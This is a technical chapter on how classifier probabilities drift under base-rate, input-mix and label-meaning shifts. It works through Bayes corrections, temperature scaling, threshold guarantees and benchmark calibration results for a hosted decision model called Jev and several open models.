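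The simplest change is in the base rate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* gives the example of a bank that sends a message to a person whenever its classifier is less than 90% confident. When the bank chooses that threshold, one message in ten is a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are, though the complaints read much as they did before.

The mix of inputs can also change. In the earlier example with two languages, a score of 0.60 was right on average because half of the messages with that score were English, with 75% violations, and half were Turkish, with 45%. If nine out of ten are now Turkish, only 48% of all messages with that score break the rule. The violation rates within each language haven't changed, so separate corrections for English and Turkish would still be right.

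Finally, the label can change its meaning while the messages and their scores stay the same, for example when a moderation team decides that quoted insults now break the rule. Labels can also differ in meaning between two existing datasets. In their benchmark of decision models, Rafe and Das asked the same question about emotions on two collections of posts. The first collection's labels came from hashtags, and the second's came from several raters who agreed. Decider-2b, which had trained on other posts from the first collection, was right 80% of the time on the first and 62% on the second. Jev's accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. The posts also came from different websites, so the labels probably explain only part of these changes.

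### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate changes, and we know the new one, we can correct calibrated scores without new labels. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message breaks the rule are

odds = P(message | violation) / P(message | no violation) × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the base rate. The first factor describes what violations and harmless messages look like, and it stays the same. Only the second factor changes, so

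new odds = old odds × [ρ_new/(1 − ρ_new)] / [ρ_old/(1 − ρ_old)]

Suppose a message has a calibrated score of 0.70 at a base rate of 30%, and the base rate falls to 3%. The old odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. The base-rate odds fall from 0.429 to 0.031, which multiplies the message's odds by 0.072. The new odds are 0.168, so the new probability is 0.168/1.168 = 0.14.

We can check this by counting. The table shows the three groups of messages from the running example, with their recalibrated scores, for a set of 10,000 messages of which 300 break the rule.

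| Score at a base rate of 30% | Break the rule | Harmless | Frequency at a base rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 210 | 1,247 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 80 | 1,663 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 6,790 | 0.001 |

With the old scores and a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the top group and makes 1,247 false positives and 90 misses. With the corrected scores, it flags nothing and makes 300 errors, all of them misses. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold should be 0.1, and the system should still flag the top group. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.88.

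On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 2.63 from every score. Antunes and colleagues include such a shift in their decision model's design. It adjusts the log-odds of the answer "none of these" for the difference between its rate in the calibration data and its rate in production, when the production rate is known.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the old scores were calibrated. The same calculation turns the top group's raw score of 0.95 into 0.58. The system would still flag the group at a threshold of 0.5, although only 14% of its messages now break the rule.

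The correction also fails when the kind of violation changes along with the number. Suppose a company installs a keyword filter in front of the classifier, and the filter removes 200 of the 210 violations in the top group of the original 1,000 messages. The base rate among the remaining 800 messages is 12.5%, so the correction divides all odds by three. This lowers the middle group's score from 0.40 to 0.18, even though the filter removed nothing from that group and 40% of its messages still break the rule. The top group's corrected score is 0.44, but only 10% of its remaining messages break the rule.

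Multiplying the odds can't change a score of exactly 0 or 1, because the odds are already zero or infinite. On five classification datasets, Jev gave the correct option a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, according to *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift*.

Often the new base rate is unknown. A method from 2002 by Saerens and colleagues estimates it from unlabelled messages:

1. Average the scores of the new messages to get a first estimate of the base rate.
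2. Correct every score for that base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores to get a better estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

For the 10,000 messages in the table, the first three estimates are 18.5%, 13.3% and 10.5%, and the later ones approach the true 3%. Stopping after the first estimate would overestimate the number of violations by a factor of about six.

A general-purpose model has no training base rate for a new task, so ρ_old has no obvious value. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift* uses the model's average prediction on unlabelled development examples instead. It tests this on simulated shifts, which change the proportions of the classes in the test set but not the text within each class. The correction lowered Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.7 percentage points on the tone of financial news and by 1.8 points on hate speech. Its effect on the other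 three datasets was not statistically significant. Recalibrating on labelled examples helped much more.

The same experiment compared Jev with a fine-tuned DeBERTa model on 50 moderate shifts. Jev's ECE rose significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one of the five datasets, by 1.7 points. Jev's ECE without any shift was much larger than that difference, at 0.095 on financial news and 0.279 on hate speech. These figures concern confidence in the chosen answer, so they are weaker evidence of how a large change in the base rate affects the probability of "yes".

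### Can a general-purpose classifier be calibrated?

TypeSafe AI tells every customer that Jev's probabilities are calibrated. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the claim means that training calibrates Jev's probabilities against outcomes but doesn't guarantee that any single answer is right. The company lets customers choose the threshold.

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, objects that no such model can be calibrated for everyone. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same input and prompt, so its probabilities may be calibrated for one company and not the other. Molas recommends that users treat Jev's outputs as scores that rank cases well, and fit Platt scaling to a few hundred of their own labelled examples.

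The argument is correct for identical requests. Suppose both companies receive the message "Your invoice is attached", and it is spam 70% of the time at one company and 10% at the other. If each sends Jev only that text and the same question, any score will be wrong for at least one of them.

But each company can add details to its request, such as the sender's address, whether the company has dealt with the sender before, the exact rule and even the base rate. A model that used all this correctly could give each company the right probability. It would also stay calibrated when the mix of requests changed, as long as the same request still had the same chance of a yes. Antunes and colleagues point out that the request is the only way to adapt Jev to a particular domain.

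So general calibration is possible in principle but difficult, because the customer has to know what makes its data unusual and write it down, and the model has to use that information. Two tests of Jev suggest that a model may not use it. Molas cites one in which Jev gave heads a probability of 0.92 for a coin that the prompt described as fair. In the other, cited by Islam, Jev predicted face 1 on all 400 rolls of a fair die, with an average probability of 83%. These questions are artificial, however, so they are weak evidence about ordinary classification.

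### Jev on 37 public datasets

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They sent Jev about 346,000 requests from 37 datasets, using one fixed template per dataset and no examples. They also read the token probabilities of two open models on the same requests. The table shows the ECE after pooling the answers of each type. For yes/no questions, the ECE measures the calibration of the probability of "yes".

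| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among options, 22 datasets | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes/no question, 8 datasets | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes/no questions at once, mostly about rare labels | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

The ECE of 0.028 supports the company's claim for the average over many tasks. But a customer has only one task, and the ECE on single datasets ranged from 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for emotions. Three large datasets supplied 63% of the pooled answers, and the unweighted average ECE over the 22 datasets was 0.061. Jev's average confidence exceeded its accuracy on 20 of the datasets. The gap was largest where accuracy was low, so customers with hard tasks have the most reason to doubt the probabilities.

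Jev's yes/no probabilities were, on average, too low on single questions and too high when a request asked about many labels. On the single questions, its average probability of "yes" was 46.5%, and the true rate was 51.8%. With many labels, such as 28 possible emotions in one comment, the average was 20.9% and the true rate only 4.1%. Deußer and colleagues explain that Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions. Each question lacked information about the base rate, as Molas's argument would predict. A useful further test would be to state the base rate in the request and see whether the probabilities move toward it.

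TypeSafe AI could not correct both errors by applying one more shift to all yes/no answers, because some probabilities are too low and others too high. Choosing thresholds on the customer's own labels can help. For finding unfair clauses in terms of service, thresholds chosen on 1,000 labelled examples raised Jev's F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. For detecting prompt injections, a threshold of 0.5 missed half of them, even though the AUROC was 0.98. But for German contract clauses that might be legally void, a new threshold didn't help, because the AUROC was only 0.78.

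Jev's training for calibration also gave it no clear advantage over a good open model. Averaged over the 33 datasets with suitable questions, its ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma.

### The same requests sent to many models

Rafe and Das's benchmark covers fewer tasks and many more models. It tests eight decision models from six families and four general-purpose language models on the same requests, and compares them with classifiers trained on each task's own labels. The tasks include the workflow decisions and the 150 intents described earlier, and four from social science: predicting whether a discussion will turn into personal attacks, whether a participant holds a position of power, which emotion a post expresses and how polite a request is. The reference answers for the workflow decisions come from a small language model, so accuracy on them measures agreement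 with that model.

The table shows the ECE of the confidence in the chosen answer. The first number in each cell uses the model's original probabilities, and the second uses probabilities rescaled with a temperature fitted on separate labelled examples of the same task.

| Task | Jev | Kev-9B | decider-2b | Qwen3.6-27B, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 0.033, 0.032 | 0.087, 0.047 | 0.094, 0.036 | 0.061, 0.029 |
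| Intents | 0.032, 0.032 | 0.377, 0.046 | 0.035, 0.025 | 0.044, 0.035 |
| Personal attacks | 0.365, 0.084 | 0.270, 0.075 | 0.444, 0.081 | 0.427, 0.053 |
| Power | 0.247, 0.069 | 0.120, 0.037 | 0.228, 0.055 | 0.294, 0.047 |
| Emotion | 0.314, 0.073 | 0.057, 0.051 | 0.043, 0.034 | 0.371, 0.055 |
| Politeness | 0.085, 0.048 | 0.150, 0.094 | 0.236, 0.065 | 0.161, 0.039 |

Every model in the table is well calibrated on some task and badly calibrated on another. Jev needs no correction on workflows and intents, but its ECE is about 0.37 on predicting personal attacks, a yes/no task it gets right 56% of the time. Fitting a temperature on the task's own labels removes most of the calibration error in nearly all the bad cases.

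The remaining confidence is often of little use. On the social-science tasks, users could accept at most 17% of any model's decisions while keeping errors to 5%, except with decider-2b and a model derived from it on the emotion task. Decider-2b did well on emotions and intents, but it had trained on other examples from both datasets, and its developers fitted its built-in temperature on data that included 201 of the 800 intent requests in the test. If a model has already seen the benchmark, its published calibration figure may be a poor guide to its calibration on new data.

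Training a model to make decisions can improve its calibration on some tasks and worsen it on others. Rafe and Das compared five open decision models with the language models they came from. All five were better calibrated on workflows and worse calibrated on predicting personal attacks. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift* found a similar split for Nimble-9B, which differs from Qwen3.5-9B only by a LoRA adapter. The adapter lowered the ECE by 4.2 points on requests to a home assistant and raised it by 9.6 points on financial news.

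A classifier trained on the user's own labels was usually the most accurate. A fine-tuned DeBERTa was right on 79% of workflow decisions and 95% of intents, compared with 73% and 91% for Jev, and it led on every task in the table except power. Gemma-4-31B, with no task labels, came within about a percentage point of DeBERTa's accuracy on intents. DeBERTa was slightly worse calibrated than Jev on intents, with an ECE of 0.036 compared with 0.032, but better calibrated on a separate set of bank messages, with 0.022 compared with 0.073.

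### Three tests on the same bank messages

That set of bank messages, Banking77, contains customers' questions in 77 categories, and three groups have independently tested Jev on it. In Islam's test of 1,232 messages, Jev was right on 79.5% of them, and its average confidence was 88.1%. The ECE was 0.086, compared with 0.087 in Deußer and colleagues' test and 0.073 in Rafe and Das's. These results are similar even though the prompts and samples differed, so Jev's calibration on this dataset is fairly stable, but it isn't good, and it is quite different from its calibration on other data.

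Islam then fitted a temperature and measured its effect on messages left out of the fit. With 50 labels, the median ECE over repeated splits fell from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it was 0.058, so the extra labels hardly helped. A temperature probably can't correct most of the remaining error. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time, as mentioned earlier. A more flexible correction could lower the second group's confidence with less effect on the first.

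For 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0. Recalibrating those probabilities can't recover the correct category, and sending the message to Jev's second choice doesn't help either.

Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough on the police crash reports described earlier and too extreme on the bank messages. A customer who copied the correction from one task to the other would make the error worse.

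### Temperatures that did not transfer

Open decision models often come with a temperature already fitted by their developers. Kev-9B divides its logits by 2.30, and its developer reports an ECE of 0.042 on unfamiliar data. In Rafe and Das's benchmark, this temperature slightly improved calibration on workflows and more than halved the pooled error on the social-science tasks. But on the 150 intents, it raised the ECE from 0.051 to 0.377.

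Much of this is due to the number of options. Suppose the best option's logit is 8 above each of the others. The table shows that option's probability before and after dividing the logits by 2.30.

| Number of options | T = 1 | T = 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

Raising the temperature gives every wrong option a little more probability, which adds up when there are 149 of them. A temperature that suits questions with a few options can therefore leave a model severely underconfident when there are many. Yes/no classifiers avoid this problem, but a temperature fitted to a model's multiple-choice results may be too low for them and leave them overconfident.

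Antunes and colleagues found that temperatures fitted in one domain failed to transfer to another. They trained a model to make decisions for a single organisation and fitted its temperatures on synthetic documents. On other synthetic documents, the temperature for multiple-choice questions lowered the model's average confidence from 86.5% to 69.8%, close to its accuracy of 67.8%. But when the model sorted public voice-assistant requests into four possible intents, the same temperature raised the log loss from 0.123 to 0.232. The model was right on 95.6% of those requests, so lowering its confidence was the wrong correction.

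One proposed compromise for a new domain with few labels is to fit a temperature on those labels and then move it part of the way towards the general temperature, going further when the labels leave more uncertainty. The same model was well calibrated when its calibration data came from the same source as the test data. When it was trained on real legal documents and its temperature was fitted on a separate set of them, its ECE was 0.011 on 9,092 held-out documents. The labels came from the language model that the company already used, so this ECE measures how well the probabilities match that model's labels.

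Other evidence also supports calibrating with labels from the task itself. Rafe and Das report that in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), a temperature fitted on other data lowered Jev's median ECE only from 0.157 to 0.121. Guard models gained just as little from a temperature fitted on a different benchmark.

### Thresholds on new cases

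A threshold chosen for a target error rate can also miss that target on new cases. Rafe and Das chose thresholds on separate labelled data so that at most 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. On intents, Jev accepted 93% of new requests and got 4.9% of those wrong. On workflows, it accepted 17% and got 5.8% of those wrong. The 95% upper limits for these error rates were 6.6% and 8.4%, so the true rates could well be above the target.

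Learn-then-Test guarantees a limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. The team fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance and tests, for each one, whether the labelled data rule out an error rate above 5%. It then uses the lowest threshold that passes. With 50 candidates and 90% confidence overall, each test has to reach a significance level of 0.1/50 = 0.002. Even a threshold with no errors needs at least 122 accepted examples to pass, because 0.95¹²² is just below 0.002.

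This strictness means a system can make fewer decisions on its own. Jev accepted 53% of intents instead of 93%, with an actual error rate of 0.9%. It accepted 8% of workflow decisions, and most other models could accept none. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it no longer holds when the data change.

Requests outside the classifier's scope are a common case of changed inputs. With a threshold set for 5% errors on ordinary intents, Jev accepted 31% of requests that fitted none of the 150 categories. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option lowered this to 19.5%. Kev-9B accepted only 1.5% at its threshold, but it accepted fewer ordinary requests, 61% compared with 92% for Jev. The test data for a threshold should therefore include some of the irrelevant messages the system will receive.

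### Checking a classifier in use

Regularly labeling new cases is the only reliable way to notice that calibration has failed. Many teams get labels only for flagged messages, because people review only those. These labels show how many flagged messages are harmless, but not how many violations the system misses.

Suppose the corrected classifier gives the middle group a score of 0.40, and the threshold is 0.5. If a new kind of insult raises that group's true frequency to 0.60, the system should start flagging the group's messages. Reviewers who see only the top group won't see this change. A random sample of 100 messages from the middle group would reveal it clearly, because the estimated frequency would have a standard error of only about 0.05.

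Checking calibration at lower scores requires larger samples. If the frequency of violations in the bottom group rises from 2% to 5%, a sample of 400 messages from that group will contain about 20 violations instead of 8, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the 1,000-message example, that change adds 15 misses, more than doubling the group's total misses. A team can take a fixed number of messages from each score range and weight them, as Rafe and Das did with the crash reports.

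Even without labels, a change in the average score can give an early warning. In the example, the average falls from 30% to 18.5% when the base rate drops to 3%, and a fall like that is a reason to label a sample. But a steady average doesn't show that the scores are still calibrated. If a team changes its rule for what counts as a yes, the scores stay the same even though many of them are now wrong.

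Fresh labels can also show what kind of change has occurred. If the scores were calibrated before and only the base rate has changed, a new calibration regression has a slope of 1 and a nonzero intercept, so refitting the intercept is enough. If the slope has changed, the team needs to fit a new Platt correction. If AUROC has fallen, the team should look for new kinds of messages or a change in how people apply the rule.

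Changes to the model or the prompt need a separate check. A fixed set of labelled examples is useful for this, because any difference in the results must come from the system, not the data. The team then has to refit the correction on those examples and choose new thresholds for any targets it has set, such as a 5% error rate. Even small changes in wording can matter. One open model in Rafe and Das's benchmark became 6.8 points more accurate on intents when the requests gave each option's description without its code.

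Requesting a specific version of a hosted model is safer than requesting the latest one, which can change without notice. Even then, repeated requests may return different probabilities. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift* ran the same 500 examples from each of its datasets through Jev four times. On one dataset, only 19% of the examples got identical probabilities every time, and individual probabilities differed by up to 0.29. The ECE varied by at most 0.012, so a comparison between versions should use averages over the whole set.
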